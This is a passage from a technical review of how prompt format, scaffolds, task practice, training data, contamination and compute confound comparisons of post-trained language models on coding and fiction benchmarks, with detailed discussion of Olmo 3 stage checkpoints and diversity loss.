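*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on the same 164 problems, changing only the wording of the prompts. The problems came from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, and the 27 wordings varied the answer format, the role assigned to the model and the urgency of the request. GPT-4.1's score ranged over 6.1 points, GPT-4o's over 12.8 and GPT-4o-mini's over 14.6. GPT-4o scored between 75.0 and 87.8 and GPT-4.1-mini between 83.5 and 90.2, so testing the two with different wordings could reverse their order. Some of this variation is chance, since six points is only ten problems and each range compares the best and worst of 27 results.

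The reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8 on the plain prompt but averaged about 88 when asked for JSON or XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a template complements the model's hidden reasoning. More simply, the test software may have had trouble finding the code in free-form replies. Either way, a researcher who used only the plain prompt would have ranked o3-mini last of the five models.

They also note that the GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had optimized for following instructions, resisted the harmful combinations of constraints. Post-training may therefore partly determine how sensitive a model is to format. If so, testing with only one prompt can fail to separate a change in coding skill from a change in how reliably the model handles requests.

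### Agent software, reasoning and sampling

A model's score on a software engineering test can also depend on its scaffold, the agent software that lets it run commands and edit files. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a model must inspect a codebase and change it so that hidden tests pass. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the research group's scaffold, test environments and token limits. When Epoch AI re-evaluated key models, performance improved significantly even though the models had not changed. The upgrade changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much the scaffold alone contributed.

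The amount of reasoning can matter even more. Qwen3-32B's final version scored 34 points higher on LiveCodeBench with reasoning than without it, a far larger difference than the last two stages of its training made. If a newer model reasons at length and an older one answers immediately, comparing them at their default settings mostly measures the effect of reasoning. Token limits can have a similar effect. Jadhav and colleagues allowed o3-mini 4,096 tokens for its reasoning and answer, but the other models only 512.

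Sampling settings can favor the model either before or after RLHF. A low temperature suits a test that allows one answer, but more varied answers help when any of 20 can pass. The same temperature can produce less variety after RLHF than before it, so Anthropic's researchers chose settings separately for each of their largest code models.

### Practice on the kind of task in the test

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training included many similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves. A developer who adds other multiple-choice questions to the training data hasn't cheated, but the model will be better prepared for any multiple-choice test.

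They measured the effect in 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, fitting the equation

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing. c_e marks the point at which models begin to beat guessing, α is how quickly accuracy rises after that, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal pretraining compute. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

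The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also recreated the lead by giving the practice material to only some of the older models, which then scored 8.6 points higher than the rest on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K.

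A further experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had memorized the answers, because memorization should have helped in both formats the researchers tested. On ARC, a set of grade-school questions, newer models had no lead when the researchers scored the answer text to which each model gave the highest probability. The newer models led by 12 points when the researchers listed the same answers as options.

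Practice did not remove every difference. On MMLU Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition-style problems, it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice material resembled these tests less closely. The newer models may also have been somewhat better at these problems.

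Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models trained for mathematical reasoning. They first had the models practice through reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer. Each model then worked on the test questions without seeing the answers, and training rewarded whichever answer most of its attempts agreed on. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led their base model by 27 points on average before this practice, but the lead almost disappeared afterward.

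Part of this change could come from different test settings. The scores before practice came from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice themselves, with answers limited to 3,072 tokens. A check on Math-500 eased the concern about training on the test questions, since models that practiced on half of the problems did about as well on the other half.

Whether equal practice corrects an unfair comparison or erases a real achievement depends on what the comparison is for. Users don't fine-tune a model before asking it a question, so a model that can do the task without practice is better for them. But a lead that vanishes after brief practice is weak evidence that RLVR taught the model to reason in a way that its base model couldn't. None of these experiments covers coding, and Wang and Heckel's version wouldn't transfer to it easily, because correct programs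 can be written in many ways and agreement among a model's attempts is a poor sign that any of them works.

### Data mixtures and stronger teachers

Two models given the same kind of post-training can differ greatly in coding ability because they were trained on different examples. In *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models, which are weak by current standards, with SFT and changed only the data. They used 20,000 examples each of general chat, coding, and older language benchmarks rewritten as instructions. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

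| Data used for SFT | HumanEval pass@1 | Chat skills, scored by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.4 | not scored |
| Chat | 15.1 | 64.0 |
| Code | 17.9 | 62.4 |
| Benchmark tasks | 0.3 | 47.8 |
| Chat and code | 17.1 | 65.6 |
| Chat and benchmark tasks | 8.3 | 61.0 |
| Code and benchmark tasks | 18.2 | 58.2 |
| All three | 20.2 | 61.4 |

Depending on the mixture of training data, instruction tuning either nearly eliminates the model's ability to write code or improves it by about a third. The model trained only on benchmark tasks lost most of this ability. It may have learned to give short answers where a program was needed, since adding code examples prevented the loss. No mixture was best at everything, and the one with the highest coding score came fourth on chat skills. A weakness that results from a developer's choice of mixture can therefore look like a loss caused by alignment.

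The mixtures also contained more examples in total, but that probably isn't the main explanation. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, scores leveled off beyond 10,000 examples of each type.

Developers often train a smaller model to imitate answers written by a stronger model, called a teacher, and the choice of teacher also affects results. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) describes fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter coding model on solutions from three different teachers. The better a teacher did on the benchmarks, the better its student did. Students also did better when the training instructions were written in ordinary language rather than as partial code, even on HumanEval, whose problems are written as partial code.

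In Wang and Heckel's experiment, only the models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers kept their lead after every model had practiced. This suggests that a model can learn something more lasting from a teacher than familiarity with the test. The choice of examples also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned one base model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, its accuracy on Math-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

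A model trained on human preferences is hard to compare with one that learned from a strong reasoning model's answers. If the second model writes better code, the reason may be the quality of those answers rather than the training method. Preference training doesn't avoid this problem, because developers also use stronger models to write the preferred answers or to choose between answers.

Pretraining data can also change the effect of post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes applying the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining, with the learning rate adjusted for each, and reports that more pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. The same alignment method may therefore reduce one base model's performance more than another's.

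### Test problems in the training data

Contamination is a more direct problem than practice, because the model has seen the test itself. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its issues and their solutions come from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create.

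OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem statements. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to a username rule, including the line numbers. These results prove that the models had been exposed to the tasks, but they don't show how many points each model gained from it.

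The benchmark also had faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one case, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used a different name would fail. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84% on all 500 problems. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

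The two faults reinforce each other because a model that has memorized the original fix may also produce the function name that the tests require. In one Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the software's release history. The tests required this parameter, but the description did not clearly request it. A newer model can therefore score higher because its pretraining data included more discussion of these repositories, regardless of its developer's alignment method.

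Passing the tests is also a limited measure of usefulness. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories to review AI-written changes that the automatic grader had accepted. They would not have merged many of these changes.

### Compute

InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% as much compute as its pretraining. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, post-training took about 16% of the training days. Days are only a rough guide to compute, but the difference is large enough to affect comparisons. A model that has been through a long reinforcement learning run has had more training, as well as a different kind of training.

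More reinforcement learning doesn't raise every score steadily. OpenLLaMA-3B's commonsense scores, for example, rose and then fell. Comparing two methods at a single point in training can therefore mislead, because one may improve quickly and level off while the other overtakes it later. Plotting both methods' scores against compute would show this.

Parameter count can also be a poor guide to pretraining compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matched the much larger Llama 2 70B. The two models had similar pretraining compute because Llama 3 8B was trained on far more text.

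### Why a newer model's lead is not evidence for its alignment method

A newer model usually has a different base model, newer data, more training on benchmark tasks, stronger teacher models and more compute. Its developer may also have changed the alignment method, but the benchmark score reflects all of these changes together.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. After all the models received the same practice for the benchmarks, newer and older ones performed about equally, so the original lead doesn't show that developers had found alignment methods that reduce performance less. The researchers suggest that developers in early 2023 aimed their chat models at human preference and paid little attention to benchmarks, whereas later developers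 deliberately trained for benchmarks.

Suppose model A, from 2024, solves 50% of 200 coding problems and model B, from 2026, solves 70%. To separate the causes of B's lead, a tester first gives both models the same chat prompt, then gives each the prompt that suits it best, and finally fine-tunes both on the same practice problems.

| Test (invented numbers) | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
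| Same chat prompt | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Best prompt for each model | 57 | 71 | 14 |
| Best prompts, after the same practice | 68 | 74 | 6 |

In this order, format accounts for 6 points of the gap and task practice for 8, leaving 6. The split between format and practice depends on the order. If the tester had started with practice and kept the chat prompt, the scores might have been 66 and 73, because practice also teaches a model to handle the prompt. Practice would then account for 13 points and format for only 1, still leaving 6.

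The tester should also check whether 6 points could be chance. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way. But both models faced the same problems, so a more sensitive check is McNemar's test, which Jadhav and colleagues used to compare prompts. It ignores the problems that both models solved or both failed. If B alone solved 24 problems and A alone solved 12, the statistic is

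(24 − 12)² / (24 + 12) = 4.0

This is just above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance, so the remaining lead is probably real but far from certain.

Even then, the 6 points could come from B's base model, its teachers, its extra compute or memorized test problems rather than from alignment. To isolate the method, the tester would need to build a third model from A's base model, using A's data and compute but B's alignment method. If this model scored 69 after the same practice, compared with A's 68, the method would account for about one point of the original 20.

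### Controls for a fair comparison

A study that wants to credit or blame an alignment method should include most of these controls:

- Start both models from the same base checkpoint. With released models from different families, researchers can compare the products but not the methods.
- Use the same requests, the same mixture of chat, code and other tasks, and answers from the same teacher. When a method needs extra data, such as rejected answers for DPO, report the result as the effect of the method and that data together.
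- Match the training compute, or report scores at several points in each run.
- Search all training data for test problems, including paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplicates and meaning. For models whose training data is secret, private or newly written problems are safer.
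- Test several prompt formats, including the ones each model learned in training. Choose the best on separate problems and publish the results for all of them.
- Use the same agent software, tools, token limits and grader, and test more than one level of reasoning effort.
- Allow the same number of answers per problem, and put equal effort into finding good sampling settings for each model.
- Report scores before and after identical task practice. In a small GSM8K test, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while practice by SFT took 32 times as long. For code, SFT on separate programming problems is the more practical choice.
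- Repeat the training with different random seeds, and have people review some of the code that passes the tests.

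## Following one model through its published training stages

The stage tables for R1 and Qwen3 leave out the base model. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI released the base models, a checkpoint after every post-training stage, and the data for each stage. Outsiders can therefore run tests the developers never ran, including tests of fiction writing, and search the training data for test problems.

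Three lines of models start from the same 7-billion-parameter base. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. As in the other stage tables, each step changes both the data and the method.

### Coding scores along the Think line

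Ettinger and colleagues report the scores below for the Think models. MBPP+, like HumanEval+, tests models on writing short Python functions. The table includes AlpacaEval, the chat test with an LLM judge, for contrast.

| Size and test | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 | – |
| 7B, MBPP+ | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.7 | – |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | – |
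| 7B, AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| 32B, HumanEval+ | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| 32B, MBPP+ | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| 32B, LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| 32B, AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised LiveCodeBench scores by six or seven points at both model sizes, the only large coding gain. This stage used no human preference judgments, so the gain doesn't come from learning people's tastes. RLVR changed no coding score by more than 1.7 points.

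Small changes in score are hard to interpret. When the Olmo team repeated tests on the same model, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points for LiveCodeBench and MBPP+ and 0.5 for HumanEval+. Variation between training runs seems to be larger. In the team's small experiment on stage order, RLVR lowered a DPO model's LiveCodeBench score by nearly two points, while in the released 7B line it left the score almost unchanged. Unless the two runs used different settings, a difference of about two points can arise by chance.

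The last column shows the 32B model after its RLVR was extended from 750 steps to 2,300. The extra training raised its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1 and left its coding scores unchanged. Its AlpacaEval score fell five points, back to its level after SFT. By the end of RLVR, the model had lost all of its AlpacaEval gain from DPO but kept its coding gain. The 7B model did not lose its AlpacaEval gain, though its RLVR run was not extended.

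### Variety lost at each stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reviews earlier studies of diversity collapse, the narrowing of a model's answers to one prompt. Those studies reached different conclusions about which training stage causes it. Kirk and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) that RLHF made answers less varied, both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. O'Mahony and colleagues, in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), traced the narrowing in creative tasks to the reward step. Later studies attributed it to DPO in stories and to SFT in reasoning problems.

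Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of the 7B checkpoints: the base model, three Think models, three Instruct models and six RL-Zero models. Their 15 tasks covered code, mathematics, summaries, general instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from every model, using the same sampling settings. They removed the Think models' reasoning before taking measurements, so the results cover only final answers.

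For their main measure, a separate language model turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Variety is then

D = 1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers)

where eᵢ is the vector for answer i. D is 0 when all 16 answers mean the same thing and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. A second measure, the Vendi score, turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, or modes. The researchers divided the 16-by-16 table of cosines by 16, found its eigenvalues λ and computed

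V = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

If eight answers told one story and the other eight told a completely unrelated one, two eigenvalues would be ½ and the rest 0, so V would be 2.

The table below shows the share of the base model's variety (D) that remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks. It also shows results for code and for WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story prompts. MBPP is the original version of MBPP+ and has fewer tests.

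| Checkpoint | Variety kept (%) | HumanEval pass@1 | MBPP pass@1 | Story modes | Story wins against base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 1.6 | 23.9 | 6.9 | – |
| Think, SFT | 38 | 86.7 | 41.0 | 2.9 | 96.8 |
| Think, DPO | 34 | 86.5 | 40.6 | 2.6 | 98.0 |
| Think, RLVR | 38 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 2.6 | 97.3 |
| Instruct, SFT | 62 | 63.4 | 32.3 | 3.2 | 93.1 |
| Instruct, DPO | 39 | 73.3 | 32.9 | 2.8 | 96.9 |
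| Instruct, RLVR | 34 | 81.2 | 37.8 | 2.6 | 97.3 |
| RL-Zero, six models | 93 | 1.1 to 66.5 | 24.1 to 25.4 | 6.7 to 7.0 | 49 to 55 |

SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. DPO removed another 4% of the base model's variety in the Think line and 23% in the Instruct line. RLVR then restored 4% in the Think line and removed another 5% in the Instruct line. Both lines ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety.

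Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to data. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models were trained on a broader mixture, including answers from three OpenAI models. But the Olmo team started Instruct SFT from the Think model that had just finished SFT, not from the base model, so variety first fell to 38% and then rose to 62%. Since SFT lowered variety the first time and raised it the second, it doesn't have a fixed effect on variety.

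The rise in variety is weaker evidence for broad data than it seems, because HumanEval accuracy fell from 86.7% to 63.4% in the same step, and wrong answers tend to differ from one another more than right ones do. On stories, the second round of SFT recovered only about 12% of the variety that the first had removed.

DPO had a small effect in the Think line, probably because the model's answers had already become similar by the time DPO began, leaving little difference between them for DPO to act on. In the Instruct line, the model still gave a range of answers at that point, and DPO cut the less common ones.

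Reinforcement learning alone preserved 93% of the variety, but most of the RL-Zero models improved very little. Five of the six scored below 3% on HumanEval in this test, and an LLM judge rated their stories about level with the base model's. The exception, a code model that the Olmo team trained for longer, reached 66.5% on HumanEval and still produced 6.9 story modes, so a model can become much better at passing a coding test without its fiction becoming less varied. Its stories didn't get better either, winning 49% of comparisons, as one would expect from training that never rewarded stories.

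The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models repetitive. They inserted an empty reasoning section to make the models answer immediately. HumanEval accuracy fell by 32 points, while story variety rose only from 2.6 modes to 2.8. They report no recovery of variety on any task, but their table shows a large one for summaries of news articles, where D rose from 0.09 to 0.22. Those summaries also got much worse, winning 50% of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 98%, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries. For fiction, users can't restore the lost variety by switching off the reasoning.

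### Better stories, and fewer of them

On story prompts, the base model's 16 answers amounted to 6.9 modes, while each finished model's answers amounted to about 2.6. GPT-4.1-mini, the LLM judge, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's 97.3% of the time. SFT accounted for most of both changes. Before preference training began, the Think model's answers already amounted to only 2.9 modes, and its stories had a 96.8% win rate against the base model's.

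After post-training, the stories became more alike in meaning even though their wording became more varied. A measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to about 0.8 for the finished models, so a reader who compared only vocabulary would conclude that post-training had made the stories more varied.

The base model's low vocabulary figure suggests that it often repeated itself, and a base model may not write a story at all when asked for one. Off-topic text also counts as variety. Stories have no equivalent of the tests that can remove failed code, so nobody knows how many of the 6.9 modes were stories that anyone would want to read. A 97% win rate over such a weak opponent is also unimpressive. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as supplementary because LLM judges are unreliable on creative work.

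The study also has no human stories written to the same prompts, so it is hard to say whether 2.6 modes is a little low or very low. Sixteen writers given the same prompt would share a subject and perhaps a setting, and their stories would score well below 16 modes.

### Lost solutions or lost mistakes

For code, the researchers measured D twice, over all answers and over correct answers only, to separate two kinds of narrowing. A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong, and this loss is harmless. They also become less varied when the model keeps writing the same correct program, and that lost variety might have been useful.

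| Test | Base, all answers | Instruct, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 |

On HumanEval, D fell by 0.318 over all answers but by only 0.032 over correct ones, so about nine-tenths of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers. On MBPP, D fell by 0.222 over all answers and by 0.138 over correct ones, so about 62% of the loss remained among correct programs. The same calculation gives 65% for the Think line. The paper's text puts this share at 38%, but the Instruct figures give 38% as the share due to removing errors, so the two shares may be swapped in the text.

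Correct programs also became more alike in structure after post-training, mainly on MBPP. The researchers broke each program into the nested pieces a Python interpreter would parse it into, and measured the distance between two programs by how few pieces they shared. On MBPP, this distance fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 for Think and stayed at 0.59 for Instruct.

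The HumanEval result may understate the narrowing. The correct-only figure counts only problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 tries. The base model did so mostly on easy problems, which may have only one natural solution, while the finished models' figure covers nearly the whole test. Researchers dispute how much such narrowing hurts a user who samples many answers, but on MBPP the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct was almost the same for the base model (54.0%) and Instruct (53.2%).

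HumanEval is also less trustworthy than MBPP because more of its text appears in the training data. Karouzos and colleagues searched the SFT and DPO data for runs of 13 words that also appear in the tests. Matches with the Think SFT data covered 21.5% of HumanEval's text, and matches with the Instruct SFT data covered 30.1%. The figures for the two DPO sets were 14.7% and 20.9%. Across all four sets, the overlap was at most 1.3% for MBPP and zero for the story prompts. A match doesn't prove that a model saw the solution, since programs share a lot of standard phrasing.

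In the Instruct line, DPO added ten points on HumanEval but less than one on MBPP, so its apparent benefit to coding comes almost entirely from the test with the greater overlap. RLVR added eight points on HumanEval and five on MBPP, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

### Narrative flattening

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the models finish human-written stories and compared the results with each author's own ending. They used the 32B base model and the three Instruct checkpoints that follow it. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had every model write five continuations from each cut.

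Their first measure is how unevenly a story moves between subjects. They turned each sentence into a vector and measured the distance from each sentence to the next. Unevenness is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. A story that stays on one scene for a paragraph and then skips ten years ahead scores high, and one that moves by the same amount with every sentence scores low.

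For the second measure, a classifier labeled the main emotion in each sentence. The researchers counted sentences that expressed conflict (such as anger or disgust), surprise or curiosity, or no particular emotion. The third measure was how much style varied from story to story, calculated from vectors designed to capture style but not subject matter. The table gives results for the *New Yorker* stories.

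| Source of the ending | Unevenness | Conflict, surprise or curiosity (% of sentences) | Neutral (%) | Variation in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 0.104 | 41.0 | 28.7 | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.096 | 79.2 | 13.2 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.089 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.081 | 22.0 | 43.1 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.081 | 20.7 | 45.1 | 0.52 |

Unevenness was 8.0% below the human level for the base model, 15.1% below after SFT and 22.2% below after DPO, and it stayed there. The final model's jumps were more alike than the human ones, but this wasn't because it stayed on one subject, since its average jump was slightly larger (1.167 against 1.133). Shuffling the sentences of an ending lowered unevenness by 0.023 for human authors and by only 0.005 for the final model, so the model's unevenness depended much less on sentence order.

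The base model's 8% shortfall comes mostly from the prompt. The base model received only the story so far, while the other three received a chat message asking them to continue it in the same style. When Li and colleagues put that instruction in front of the base model's text, its unevenness rose to within about 1% of the human level. Nearly all of the final 22% loss therefore arose in post-training.

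The pattern differed somewhat in the other two collections. The base model matched the workshop writers in unevenness and slightly exceeded the amateurs. For workshop stories, SFT lowered unevenness to about 18% below the human level, and later stages changed it little. For amateur stories, unevenness ended about 23% below the human level, much the same as for *The New Yorker*. The paper's claim that post-training compresses professional fiction most therefore holds for emotion and style but not for unevenness.

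Emotion changed more than rhythm. The base model's prose had more conflict and surprise than human prose. SFT brought both close to the human level, and DPO cut them to about half that level. Fear and sadness didn't decline in the same way and ended slightly above the human level. The emotion classifier agreed with its reference labels on only about two-thirds of sentences in a four-way test. Li and colleagues argue that such errors make differences harder to see but don't create them. That holds if the classifier errs equally often on human and machine prose, but they did not show that it does.

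The style figures need the most care because much of the base model's variation came from its short continuations and the missing instruction. With the instruction, and on a slightly different set of stories, its variation fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. The later stages are easier to compare fairly because they share a prompt format and produce texts of similar length. After DPO, a model's five continuations of the same opening varied less than half as much in style as they did after SFT.

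Post-training also made the models adapt less to the style of the story they were continuing. On a measure of stylistic distance, the human collections were up to 0.61 apart, while the final model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. Although instructed to keep the original's tone, style and voice, the model finished a *New Yorker* story and an amateur one in nearly the same style. That style was close to that of the workshop and amateur writers, and on workshop stories the final model came closer to the human style than the base model had.

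One could see these changes as good editing, since an editor also cuts melodrama and steadies a wandering text. Li and colleagues reply that post-training overshoots, leaving the emotional content farther from human writing than it was in the base model. Their figures don't support this for conflict and surprise, where the final model is about 20 points below the human level but the base model was 38 points above it. The final model is farther from the human level only for neutral sentences, and by less than one point. Their stronger reply is that the final model's style resembles fiction from *The New Yorker* least, although that fiction is heavily edited.

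No readers took part in the study, and the researchers don't say whether the flatter endings are worse. An even rhythm might bore a reader of literary fiction but suit someone who wants a bedtime story.

### One family, one order and changing prompts

Both studies of variety used Olmo 3. Li and colleagues also did a limited comparison of the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In all nine combinations of model and story collection, the finished version had less unevenness and a smaller share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity. Changes in style were less consistent, and Llama's style became more varied on the workshop and amateur stories. The first two effects therefore go in the same direction in models other than Olmo, but these comparisons can't show which training stage caused them.

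The order of the stages is a bigger obstacle to working out what each one did. In the Think and Instruct lines, RLVR always came last, after SFT and DPO had caused most of the narrowing, so its effect may be small because of its position. The RL-Zero models don't settle this, because they differ in their training data as well as in their starting point. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use their knowledge, lists stage checkpoints for Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO. Repeating the measurements of variety on those checkpoints would help show how much the order matters.

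The change of prompt format between the base model and SFT affects code even more than fiction. Ettinger and colleagues give the 7B base model a HumanEval score of 49.1, while Karouzos and colleagues give it 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. SFT in the Think line therefore raised the score by nearly 40 points if the base model started at 49.1, or by 85 if it started at 1.6. For the same reason, the longer-trained RL-Zero code model may have reached 66.5% mostly by learning to present its code in the expected form, especially as its MBPP score hardly rose.

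*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), a study of the solutions that models choose by default, tried to include the Olmo 3 base model but had to drop it. Only 7% to 17% of the outputs from that model and two RL-Zero models were valid. Showing a base model what an answer looks like partly solves this problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 base models three worked examples, once with lists and bold type and once with the same content in plain text, to show the effect of formatting.

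The Think models' SFT and DPO checkpoints come with different default system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. *Many Solutions, One Answer* found that the share of answers using a model's most common solution changed between the two checkpoints when each ran with its own default prompt. When both ran with the same system prompt, the tests no longer confirmed an effect of DPO.

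## Training experiments on code

Developers choose the order, data and goals of the training stages they publish. Researchers who run the training themselves can change one of these at a time, but few can afford to do this on a large model. Most of the models in the experiments below have between 1 and 34 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best models of 2026. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely than its size to carry over to those models.

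### Instruction tuning and gaps in existing code

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* compares seven base code models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. HumanEval Infilling and SAFIM test whether a model can fill gaps in code, and BigCodeBench tests whether it can complete a function given the opening lines and a comment. The table gives pass@1 before and after tuning.

| Model | HumanEval Infilling | SAFIM (gaps, four languages) | BigCodeBench (completion) |
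|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 26.2 → 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 39.7 → 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 51.8 → 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 54.6 → 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | – | 47.5 → 26.8 | 27.2 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | – | 60.3 → 23.6 | 38.5 → 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 68.0 → 70.6 | 64.3 → 11.0 | 47.0 → 49.4 |

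All seven completion scores rose, though DeepSeek's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Six of the seven SAFIM scores fell. The table leaves out two DeepSeek results on HumanEval Infilling because the paper's averages show losses of more than 20 points, while its problem-by-problem counts show gains of four or five.

Two models did better on HumanEval Infilling after tuning. The smallest Qwen model gained 18.6 points, which the researchers think may be due to memorization, though they can't check because the training data is not public. The largest DeepSeek model gained 2.6 points, which could be chance, but it lost 53 points on SAFIM.

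The researchers sorted samples of 50 failed answers by hand according to how the models failed. Many contained surplus code, such as an extra function or code that continued past the end of the gap. On HumanEval Infilling, surplus code accounted for 10% of failures by Qwen's 7B base model and 48% of failures by its tuned version. For DeepSeek's 6.7B model, the share rose from 42% to 94%.

By a rough calculation, surplus code accounts for about 18 points of the tuned Qwen model's 38% failure rate on the gaps. If trimming it fixed every one of those answers, the tuned model would score about 80%, while the same correction would bring the base model to only about 74%. Trimming would fix fewer in practice, but much of the loss on this test seems to come from failing to stop in the right place. On SAFIM, by contrast, surplus code made up 22% of the Qwen model's failures both before and after tuning.

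The researchers also built two tests from the same set of Python classes. Qwen's 14B model improved from 36.1 to 63.6 at writing a whole method from a comment, but fell from 82.5 to 78.8 at supplying a single missing line. They conclude that tuned models rely more on natural-language instructions and less on the surrounding code. But the single-line test accepts only the original line, so a different line that works just as well counts as a failure.

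These results don't show which part of the developers' tuning caused the changes, so the researchers tuned Qwen's 7B base model themselves, using SFT on two public datasets. The first has 75,000 instructions based on open-source code, and the second has 110,000 that a language model rewrote to be harder. The researchers tested 12 checkpoints during training. The table shows three of them beside the base model and the official tuned version.

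| Test | Base | After 5% of first dataset | After first dataset | After both | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling | 71.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 61.9 |
| SAFIM | 48.0 | 46.5 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| BigCodeBench (completion) | 39.7 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 27.9 | 46.5 |
| ClassEval (completion) | 35.9 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
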